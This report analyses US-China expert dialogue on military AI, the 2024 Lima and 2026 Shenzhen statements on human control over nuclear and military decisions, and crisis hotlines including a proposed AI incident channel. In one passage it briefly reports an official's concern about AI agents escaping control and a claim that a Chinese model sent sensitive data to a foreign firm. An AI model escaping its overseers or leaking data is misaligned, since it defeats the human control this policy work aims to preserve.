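In Brookings' webinar transcript *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants in the dialogue described their methods. They published nothing for the first few years, so nobody had to speak for an audience. Each side circulated memos before the early rounds. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they may expect China to field unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to cut corners on safety themselves. Meserole thought the memos weakened this argument for rushing.

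Work on vocabulary was slow. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and by early 2024 the teams had jointly interpreted 25. That August they published two parallel glossaries. At the next year's meeting in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese glossary, says the aim was to understand why the definitions differ as well as to find agreement.

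Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed scenarios for the group. She didn't reveal whether the weapon that had malfunctioned belonged to China or the United States, so that neither team had to defend its own government. The first scenarios were simple hypotheticals, and some went straight to AI and nuclear weapons. Later, when the experts met in person, they played in mixed teams. The two sides sometimes took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choice of subject revealed what it feared most.

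### Which ideas reached official texts

The strongest candidate is human control over nuclear launch decisions. Kahl told the webinar that the dialogue's members had agreed on this aim and were proud when Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024, but he did not describe how the idea got from the experts to the presidents. The United States had already made a broader written promise with Britain and France in 2022, so American officials did not need the dialogue to think of it. The dialogue may have helped more in Beijing, by showing advisers there that the Americans would accept such a promise without asking for more, though no public document traces the idea from the dialogue to them.

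Ideas from unofficial talks could reach governments in several ways. Former officials know whom to call in their old departments. CISS carries out research for the Chinese foreign ministry. It also held a seminar on military AI in July 2026, and *CISS Hosts Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026) lists among the participants experts from the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's main research institution. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, so a proposal that combines them would naturally go there, while in Washington it would have to go to several offices.

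### The paired proposals of September 2026

About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, two participants in the dialogue published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes the proposals.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection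 for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

The overlap on nuclear command systems is the most useful part because it addresses cyberattacks, which neither side's official document covers. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to cyber tools, and China's 2022 paper deals only with weapons that carry a lethal payload. But a promise that only people will start cyberattacks on these systems would be almost impossible to verify. It could even backfire if a malfunction caused an attack, because a victim who believed the promise would have more reason to assume that someone had ordered it.

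Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The AI incident channel that the presidents agreed on later that month resembles Jiang's hotline, and the timing means his proposal could have influenced it. But Horowitz and Scharre had already suggested a hotline for autonomous systems in 2021, and Qi had called for a channel on military AI in June. The presidents did not act on Jiang's request for a shared definition. He was still asking for one two years after the glossaries came out, which shows how far the experts were from a common text.

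### Do the talks persuade anyone who does not attend?

A sceptic would say that these experts mostly convince one another. The people who attend already take the dangers of military AI seriously, and the officers who buy drones usually don't attend. Most of the evidence that the talks have influence comes from participants, their funder or former officials who took part in such talks. China's political system is a further obstacle. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States in a crisis until the top leaders have settled on a response. Chinese academics may therefore agree with their American counterparts and still have no influence on that decision.

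The participants concede part of this. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said in the webinar that tension between the two countries had limited progress, and that the trust the dialogue built was among its own experts. She defended the dialogue by saying that scholars should do the research while governments are not ready to talk, so that it exists when they are. Chan, speaking about AI talks in general, said that official dialogue matters because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". Qi claims that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact", but he also wants them to get past bureaucratic barriers and reach decisions about military forces.

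Xiao's defence is the most convincing because it does not depend on proving that a president took an idea from a seminar. Officials had no published glossary to work from when they discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Two now exist, and they could save a new working group months of arguing about words, but only if its members know about them. The economic officials who lead the current dialogue have had little reason to read them.

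## Leaders' statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have made statements about human control without first agreeing on what control means. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed one sentence about nuclear weapons, which both governments published. Donald Trump and Xi reportedly reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen two years later, covering major military operations of any kind. Only one American official has described it.

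### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023, days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two men would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. At the summit they agreed only that their governments would talk about the risks of AI. A pledge came a year later.

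American officials continued to ask China and Russia for a statement like the one the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that Washington would welcome one. The talks in Geneva later that month produced no statement, and in September China did not endorse the Seoul text on military AI. China may have been reluctant because it would have been joining a text written by Washington and its allies. Any promise about nuclear command also invites questions about arrangements that Beijing keeps secret.

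Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the change in Lima, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). A reporter noted that China had refused to sign the Seoul text and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak to Chinese decision-making. When pressed, he said the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside but had it now, and he left the reporter to "fill in the gaps".

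Chinese officials have not explained why Xi accepted the principle. Dawn reported that the foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request from journalists, and the further account of the meeting that the ministry published the next day gives the wording but no reason for it. Among former officials, Colin Kahl has come closest to an explanation. He said unofficial talks had already found agreement on the principle, but that does not explain why Xi accepted it.

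One plausible reason China accepted the Lima sentence is that it was narrower than the 2022 text. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and briefings that lead up to it, so China could agree without changing anything. China was also one of two equal authors this time. The timing may have helped too, since Biden had two months left in office and could not ask for more later.

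### What each government published

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the main Chinese readout contain almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons, but the sentences around it differ. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints the two side by side. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which China's Foreign Ministry published on 17 November, removes most of the differences.

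| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | China's Foreign Ministry overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI talks | "Candid and constructive" | Same words | Same words |
| UN resolutions on AI | Each country co-sponsored the other's | Same | Same |
| Risks of AI systems | Both leaders affirmed the need to address them and improve safety | Absent | Both affirmed the need to deal with them and make AI safer |
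| International cooperation, "AI for good" | Both affirmed | Both affirmed | Both affirmed |
| Nuclear weapons | Both "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Both "stressed" it | Both "affirmed" it |
| Military AI | Both stressed considering the risks and developing it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Both stressed considering the risks and a "prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it |

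Of the three sentences on risk, only the nuclear one appears in every version. The main Chinese readout alone suggested that Xi had agreed to nothing about military AI in general, an impression that proved wrong a day later. Chinese editors may have cut the sentence on military AI for length, or Beijing may have wanted to keep the most prominent text as narrow as possible.

The phrase "prudent and responsible" combines a word China favours with one the United States favours. In a 2021 position paper, China asked states to be prudent with military AI, and the declaration Washington promoted in 2023 has "responsible" in its title. Diplomats probably agreed on the phrase beforehand. When a reporter said to Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the nuclear language ahead of time, he did not disagree.

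Sullivan also told the reporters that the American readout would present the nuclear sentence as an agreement. The readout says more mildly that the two leaders "affirmed the need" for human control. There is no signed document, and neither president explicitly promised to do or not to do anything. Still, it was the first time China had made the statement, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it the one notable development in the American readout, which otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

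### What the Lima sentence covers

In Lima, both presidents accepted a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". "Maintain" implies that people already have this control, so neither government was admitting to a problem. They did not define "human control". Three months earlier, Chinese and American experts had published glossaries that defined "meaningful human control" differently, and the presidents avoided that dispute by leaving out "meaningful".

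The sentence appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI. This makes it slightly stronger, because a government could not excuse an automatic launch system by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

The phrase "the decision to use" restricts the sentence most. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and in China the Central Military Commission under Xi holds that authority. Each government can therefore identify a person who decides. But software could shape or pre-empt that decision in several ways, and the sentence covers only some of them.

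**AI classifies a missile warning.** Suppose software at an early-warning centre combines satellite and radar data and labels a bright plume as a missile launch. Aides tell the president that an attack is under way, and the president, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide, orders retaliation. Even if the plume came from a burning gas pipeline and the result is a catastrophe, the order is consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision. The 2022 pledge also covered the warning stage through the word "informing", which has no equivalent in the Lima text, though a stricter reader could object that someone who sees only the software's conclusion does not really control the choice.

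An AI system could list possible strikes, along with the option to wait, and rank them by predicted outcome. The leaders' sentence on human control does not apply to this ranking as long as the leader can pick any option or none, because the ranking is then only advice. It would apply if the system were set to carry out the top option unless somebody objected within two minutes. A leader who hesitated or lost the connection could then start a nuclear war by saying nothing. A government might argue that a veto is a form of control, but it gives the leader less control than making the decision would.

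The sentence on maintaining human control applies most clearly to a system that retaliates automatically. In such a system, a computer sends launch orders to the missiles after sensors register nuclear explosions and contact with the capital is lost. A government could still say that a person made the decision earlier by switching the system on. That defence is weak, because people who "maintain" control must presumably still have it when the missiles leave. A system that instead passes the launch decision to officers in a protected bunker would comply.

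An autonomous conventional weapon could attack nuclear forces without any person approving the strike. For example, an uncrewed submarine could follow a missile submarine and sink it with an ordinary torpedo, or a group of drones could destroy mobile launchers in a forest. The Lima statement's sentence on human control would not apply, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet the victim may fear that it is about to lose the rest of its nuclear forces and decide to use them first. Only the statement's sentence on developing military AI prudently is relevant to this case, and it sets no limit on using that AI.

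The sentence therefore rules out a design that neither government is known to want, but does not restrict the uses of AI that both have reason to pursue. Sullivan more or less conceded the first point when he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He said the real danger was that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces".

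### Why nobody can check it, and what a breach would look like

Neither government's text provides for inspections, data exchanges or a meeting to discuss compliance. Sullivan described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control.

Checking these statements would be very hard even if both sides wanted to. The evidence is inside command centres, warning software and launch procedures, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector allowed into the room would have trouble telling whether the officer at the console weighs the information or just presses a button when an alert appears.

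A nuclear launch that no human ordered would undeniably breach the statement, but by then the statement would have failed at its purpose. Signs of a breach might appear earlier. A government might announce an automatic retaliation system, since such a system deters enemies only if they know about it. A defector might bring out a manual, or an intelligence agency might detect an exercise in which an order went from sensors to launchers without a crew's approval. Except perhaps after an announcement, the accused government could reply that a person was able to step in.

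The Lima statement provides no forum for complaints like the annual review between the American and Soviet navies. If Washington or Beijing accused the other of violating the statement, it would have to protest through ordinary diplomacy or publish its evidence and risk exposing how it got that evidence.

### Xi's line in September 2026

The next prominent statement came from Xi's state visit to Washington. Lonergan quotes the line "AI must be kept under human control" from the English version of the Chinese readout and treats it as an echo of the 2024 agreement.

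Xinhua's full Chinese text of the talks on 24 September attributes the line on human control to Xi alone. In the same passage, he calls both countries AI powers that should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and says AI should serve human progress. The Chinese term for "control" is *guankong*, which also suggests management or regulation. In this account, Trump replies that AI concerns humanity's future and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and cooperate more, but he does not mention human control.

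The AI passages that Lonergan quotes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) set up the dialogue and the incident channel but do not mention human control. So in September China stated its position on human control in Trump's presence, but the two countries did not issue a second joint statement on it.

Xi's September statement also had a different subject. In Lima the leaders had spoken about the decision to use nuclear weapons, which a person either controls or does not, while in September Xi spoke about AI in general. His statement covers chatbots, power grids and drones as well as warheads, but it doesn't specify what a general or an engineer should do.

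### Shenzhen, by one man's account

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, that their understanding on military AI was one of the main achievements of the trip. He described it in three ways within a few minutes, all quoted by AsiaOne. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence), that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

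The Chinese accounts do not contain any of this. In Xinhua's English version, Xi says the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. The word "military" does not appear. Xinhua's fuller Chinese text also attributes this statement to Xi. Its separate paragraph on what both sides agreed contains one new commitment, to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The text names four Chinese officials who attended, none from the armed forces.

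There seems to be no written American text either. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from 19 November, promotes a Fox News interview in which Trump discussed super intelligence, but he gave that interview before he met Xi. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). His statement is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. The public record of the commitment about military operations therefore rests on Treasury Secretary Bessent's description in a television interview.

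Bessent's phrasing leaves a small possibility that there is more to the understanding. He spoke of what "it says", as though he had a document in mind, though he may have been speaking loosely on television. AsiaOne's report also mentions "other safeguards" besides human involvement, without naming them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

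China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. In 2024 the main Chinese readout also left out military AI, and the foreign ministry confirmed the wording a day later. But no similar Chinese confirmation of Bessent's account has surfaced. Negotiators had also prepared the Lima language beforehand, whereas the Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour by Ng's account, used interpreters, and also had to cover trade, Taiwan, Iran and overall relations. Xi could easily have delivered his usual line about human control and Trump agreed, with Bessent later adding the military meaning. The two presidents may instead have discussed weapons explicitly, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish this until its own military had worked out what to say.

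### The four cases under the new wording

Bessent's three phrases differ in meaning, so the result depends on which is closest to what the presidents agreed. Xi's 2026 statement is included for comparison.

| Case | Lima, 2024 | Xi's line, 2026 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifies a missile warning | No | Yes, but only as a general demand that people control the software | Perhaps, if a classification is a "military decision"; no, if only launching a "major military operation" counts |
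| AI ranks response options | No, unless the top option goes ahead by default | Same general demand | A leader who chooses from the list is "involved", so the ranking is allowed |
| A system retaliates automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the person who switched it on might count as "involved" |
| An autonomous conventional strike hits nuclear forces | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, if the strike is "major" and no person launched it |

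The last row shows the main gain of Bessent's wording over the Lima sentence, which did not cover conventional weapons. A deliberate attack on a country's missile submarines or launchers would be a major operation by any ordinary standard, so under Bessent's wording a machine could not begin one by itself.

But the wording applies only to the launch. If an admiral orders a hundred drones into an area and their software decides which vehicles to hit, a human has launched the operation, even if nobody intended the drones to attack nuclear launchers parked among ordinary lorries. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as "major". The side that attacks a single radar may consider it a minor raid, while the side that relied on that radar for warning may see the start of a nuclear war.

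"Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", as "involvement" was in the 2022 pledge. A technician who loads the target list would count as involved. One of Bessent's phrases describes the software making the decision with some human participation, the reverse of the Lima arrangement, in which a person decides. He probably did not choose his words with that in mind. But if negotiators ever put the understanding in writing, his wording would extend it from nuclear weapons to all major operations while lowering the standard for the human role. The older Lima sentence would still protect better against automatic nuclear retaliation.

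The choice of wording would also affect weapons that already act without approval. Ship defences can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could authorise each shot. The phrase "any military decisions" might require a crew to be involved in every interception, which would make the defences useless, whereas "major military operation" would leave the defences unaffected. Neither navy is likely to accept the broader phrase, so the narrower one is the more realistic reading.

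### Are such statements worth having?

At the nuclear treaty conference in May 2026, Russia called a reference to human control unnecessary. It was not discussing Lima, but this was the bluntest expression of the view that a promise not to let a computer launch missiles changes nothing if no government intends to do so.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made a related complaint about the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen. He welcomed its line that a nuclear war must never be fought, but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." He was not speaking about AI, but his complaint also applies to the Lima sentence, which states a principle without a programme for acting on it. Newsweek's Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use 52 days after the leaders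 of the five nuclear powers made the same vow.

Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He saw the statement as a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety, on which the governments had agreed very little. In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, written for the political news site GZERO, Nover (2024) went further and called the statement a big victory for Biden.

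Chris Meserole, who helped start the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, told a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that useful nuclear norms had begun between two rivals and then spread to other countries. He said he and his colleagues hoped AI would follow the same path, and he thought there was already some evidence for this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, told the same audience that the presidents had agreed to put a safe, human system in place for nuclear weapons. This overstates the agreement, because the readouts contain no obligation to put anything in place.

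Later events have given little support to the idea that the principle would spread. China and the United States had both accepted it before the May 2026 conference, but the wording was still dropped from the conference's draft. The two countries have not built much on it either. When asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not". The nuclear sentence does not appear in the published Chinese accounts of the September and November 2026 meetings or in the American passages that Lonergan quotes, although Bessent's wording would cover a nuclear launch.

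Lonergan, who defends the 2026 measures more modestly as confidence-building, thinks AI could create dangerous instability even if neither country ever lets it make the launch decision, because armed forces are building it into so many of the steps that lead up to that decision. Her argument supports keeping lines of communication open, but it also strengthens the sceptics' case against the Lima sentence, because most of what worries her happens before the launch decision that the sentence covers.

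The best argument for promising to keep humans in control while that is easy is that it may become harder. If a rival's missiles become faster or its drones better at finding submarines, planners in Washington or Beijing may propose an automatic response because a leader would no longer have time to give an order. An official who opposed them could cite a sentence that both presidents endorsed and both governments published. The statement is non-binding, so either government could drop it, but someone would have to propose doing so, and the other government would have a reason to protest if it found out.

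Officials on both sides cannot yet use the Shenzhen understanding in this way. An American official could quote Bessent, but a Chinese official could quote only Xi's general statement about AI, which does not specifically address weapons. The action plan that the presidents ordered would be a natural place for a shared sentence on military operations. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

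## Hotlines and the new channel for AI incidents

Even when rival powers promise human control, their officers need to know whom to call if an AI system does something nobody intended. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents, but by early December neither government had announced that it was open. The two countries' armed forces have had a telephone link since 2008, but China has mostly declined to use it in the crises the United States wanted it for.

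### Booking a call

American officials spent years asking for the defence telephone link. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reports that President George W. Bush raised it with Chinese President Hu Jintao in September 2007, and that talks continued when Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited China that November. David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, and Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the Chinese defence ministry's foreign affairs office, signed the agreement in Shanghai in February 2008. A former American official cited by Defense News (2009) thought the link largely symbolic, because the two countries' leaders already had their own line. According to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008), the first call came in April 2008, when Gates congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister.

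A call begins with a request from one side's staff. The caller must give 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The link therefore works more like an appointment than an emergency number. The request presumably goes to the office that Qian once headed, but someone much more senior has to decide whether the minister will talk and what he will say.

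Defence ministers usually take the calls, though the most senior officers have used the link too. A Chinese minister is outside the chain of command, so he can pass on an explanation but can't order a frigate to turn away. Interpreting roughly halves how much the two sides can say in a call. It can also change the meaning. If an American says that his navy "lost control" of a boat, the interpreter has to choose a Chinese phrase that may suggest either a technical fault or negligence. Staff on each side normally write their own notes, and neither government publishes a transcript, so the two ministers have no shared record to check if they later disagree about a promise.

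In 2015 the two militaries agreed on how to notify each other of a military crisis. But Pacific Forum (2022) found that they used the link regularly only for routine business.

### Unanswered calls in 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and then landed on Hainan. The defence link did not exist yet, but a secure line had connected the two presidents since 1998.

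Accounts of the next few hours differ. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Pacific Forum says it took 24 hours and quotes an embassy official, John Keefe, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, remembered more than 12 hours. She said, as quoted in Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*, that she traced her Chinese counterpart to Argentina, had someone take a phone to him at a barbecue, and begged him to tell his leaders to take the American call. Pacific Forum says nobody used the presidential line, while Elmgren and Koh say that calls on it went unanswered.

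On any of these versions, better telephones would not have helped, because Chinese officials wait for their top leaders before they speak, which may take days. Freeman and McFarland add that an official who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks accusations of foreign influence.

The delay in 2001 did little military harm because the encounter was already over. One aircraft had crashed and the other was parked on a Chinese runway. A twelve-hour delay would be much more dangerous if the machines involved were still moving.

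### The call China declined in 2023

By February 2023 the American and Chinese militaries had a working link and an agreed procedure for crises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. American officials had thought the link was for exactly this kind of event, but Wei refused. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

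Freeman and McFarland compare this with a call that succeeded. In the autumn of 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis with China before the election. Beijing seems to have feared an American attack and wanted to hear from the people who would carry it out. Unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about this fear, so Milley knew what to say. In 2023 the shooting was over, and the Americans had nothing to tell Wei that he urgently needed to know. Taking the call might also have looked like accepting what the US had done.

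China appears to answer calls when it needs information from the caller. Two cases are limited evidence for this, but the pattern also fits 2022, when Austin and Milley failed to reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, a time when Beijing wanted to display its anger. The pattern may help predict how China would treat an alert about AI.

The closest case to an AI incident was in 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged American radio requests to return it, then ignored them. Neither side appears to have used the defence telephone link.

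### Seat belts for speeders

Chinese officials compare crisis hotlines to seat belts for speeding drivers. They argue that American captains will sail closer to China's coast if a phone call can keep a collision from escalating. They also think that agreeing on how to handle such incidents would make the American patrols look legitimate. Some Chinese strategists treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick reassurance would weaken. Hu Bo of Peking University links China's caution to its weaker position, which he contrasts with the military balance between the United States and the Soviet Union.

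Americans reply that guesswork is worse. Freeman and McFarland recall that in 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington never asked Beijing whether to take them seriously, and China did intervene. The record since 2008 also weakens the seat-belt argument. American patrols continued through the years when Beijing left calls unanswered, so they can hardly depend on a reliable line.

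Freeman and McFarland nevertheless advise Washington to stop expecting an answer during a crisis, and to value these lines mainly for routine contact and for repairing relations afterwards. They also discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text-only line. A duty officer could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to it or making any commitment. In Lawfare in June 2024, Ruhl also proposed a hotline for AI incidents.

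### How other rivals use their lines

Most pairs of hostile nuclear powers have some kind of hotline, but *Call Me Maybe*, which investigated whether such lines deserve charitable funding, found little empirical evidence about how well they work. Experience elsewhere does show that a hotline's usefulness depends a lot on who answers and how often.

The directors general of military operations in India and Pakistan normally speak every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile and drone strikes, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Both men run operations, so they could carry out what they had agreed. Because they speak regularly, either side can call without losing face. The weekly calls did not prevent the fighting, though, and other governments were also pressing both countries to stop.

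North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea as a protest. Officials on the two sides used to exchange test calls every morning and afternoon, which made any silence easy to notice. The North stopped answering in June 2020, in a dispute over leaflets that activists had sent across the border. It resumed in July 2021, stopped two weeks later as the United States and South Korea prepared for military exercises, resumed that October and stopped again in April 2023. China's suspensions of military contact work in a similar way. Regular calls would keep an AI channel in working order, but either government could then stop answering them as a protest.

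### What the two governments have announced about AI incidents

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials at the New York talks on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Within a week both governments had announced an agreement. In the White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese sentence is the same in substance.

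Neither text names an office or gives a starting date. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

Bessent has said more about the purpose. He told Axios that his September talks had covered AI agents that escape control and people outside government who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports his view that Beijing had not realised how powerful its own openly available models were. He also said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. These are shared problems, which gives both governments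 a reason to answer, and none involves one country's armed forces harming the other's.

The interview also raises doubts about how much the presidents had settled. When it appeared on 3 October, a week after the announcement, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Trump and Xi may have agreed on a channel and left the procedure for later. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. A week later EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. The accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not report that the channel had opened.

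### Who would run it, and what would count

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue, but a treasury does not normally have a watch room for software accidents. Before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh suggested that two agencies on each side host the channel together. In Washington, the State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that has agreements with leading American companies to test models before release. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification link with Russia. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Each side would then have both diplomats and people who could understand a technical report.

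One proposal would have civilians run the channel because China tends to suspend military contacts when relations sour. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also recommend a standing forum, but they model it on the maritime safety talks between naval officers. They think such forums last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical benefit. The two proposals are compatible, since civilian officials could follow the same practices.

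It is unclear whether military incidents count. The official sentence is broad enough to include them, but Bessent's examples suggest they are excluded. According to Stan, the original American proposal concerned AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That might serve as a threshold, but it would leave each government to decide what threatens its security. Elmgren and Koh would define an incident more narrowly, as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

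Nobody has said whether companies must report into the channel either. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American laboratory hasn't reported. Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, though they would open the line before reporting improves. Bessent told Axios that companies volunteer for the government's reviews of their models. A legal duty to notify China also looks unlikely under this administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

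### A collision that nobody ordered

Suppose that four uncrewed American patrol boats are operating at night in the South China Sea. At 02:10 one of them rams a Chinese frigate, tears a hole above its waterline and injures two sailors. A recent software update made the boat's navigation system mistake the frigate for two small fishing boats, and it steered for the gap between them. Nobody on either side knows this yet. Half an hour later, the American headquarters has a rough idea of what has happened and drafts a message:

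> At 02:10 an uncrewed US Navy boat struck your frigate. We have found no order for it to do so and do not yet know the cause. We are stopping the other three boats in the area, and you should see them drifting by 02:50. Please keep your ships one kilometre away from them. We can send medical help. We will write again at 06:00.

Every part of it raises a difficulty.

| What the message says | What the sender does not yet know | What the sender would rather not reveal | Why the receiver might doubt it |
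|---|---|---|---|
| We have found no order | Whether an operator made a mistake or an intruder took over the boat | Who can command the boats, and over which radio links | Someone who had ordered an attack would write the same |
| We do not know the cause | Whether the fault lies in a sensor, the update or the data behind it | How many other boats run the same software | It sounds like stalling |
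| We are stopping the other boats | Whether the command will reach them and work | That a radio signal can stop them | A drifting boat can start again |
| Keep your ships away | How a faulty boat reacts to an approaching ship | What the boats were there to watch | The Americans may want to recover the wreck first |
| We can send medical help | How many people are hurt | Very little | Help would arrive on another warship |

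The most valuable sentence is the one about the other boats, because the Chinese crew can check it on radar without trusting anyone. The sender should not yet call the collision a software fault. That is true here, but at 02:40 it would be a guess, and if it proved wrong the Chinese would have good reason to disbelieve the next message. If the wreck is still afloat, the Chinese navy may tow it away, as it took the drone in 2016. Its engineers could then check the American explanation against the wreck.

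It isn't obvious which channel to use for the message. The defence link requires 48 hours' notice, so the two ministers would not speak until two days after the collision. The AI incident channel might be faster, but the collision might not qualify. Elmgren and Koh's definition covers incidents that require a large-scale response, and a hole in one frigate probably does not. The definition also excludes hostile acts, and the Chinese do not yet know whether the collision was one. Radioing the frigate's bridge would be quick, but would reach only an officer whose ship has just been rammed.

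### What has to be ready beforehand

At 02:11 the frigate's captain has to decide whether to fire on three more boats of the same type nearby, which is more urgent than the message. No hotline can help him with that decision. He needs agreed distances and signals for uncrewed boats, which the existing encounter rules lack. He also needs to know whether the owner would treat it as an attack if he disabled a boat that kept coming.

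Prior notification would help him too. If the Americans had announced that uncrewed boats would be in the area and explained how they behave when something fails, he could check what he saw against that description. Hudson Institute's *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little*, an older article, reports that Beijing repeatedly rejected American proposals for regular notice of naval operations, and argues that such notice would have done more than a hotline to prevent a close encounter with a submarine. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (2014) has since created a framework, but its two original annexes cover major policy announcements and the observation of exercises. The two sides can add annexes by consent, so one on uncrewed vessels would not require a new treaty. It would not require public disclosure either, because neither side may show the other's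 notices to third parties without written approval.

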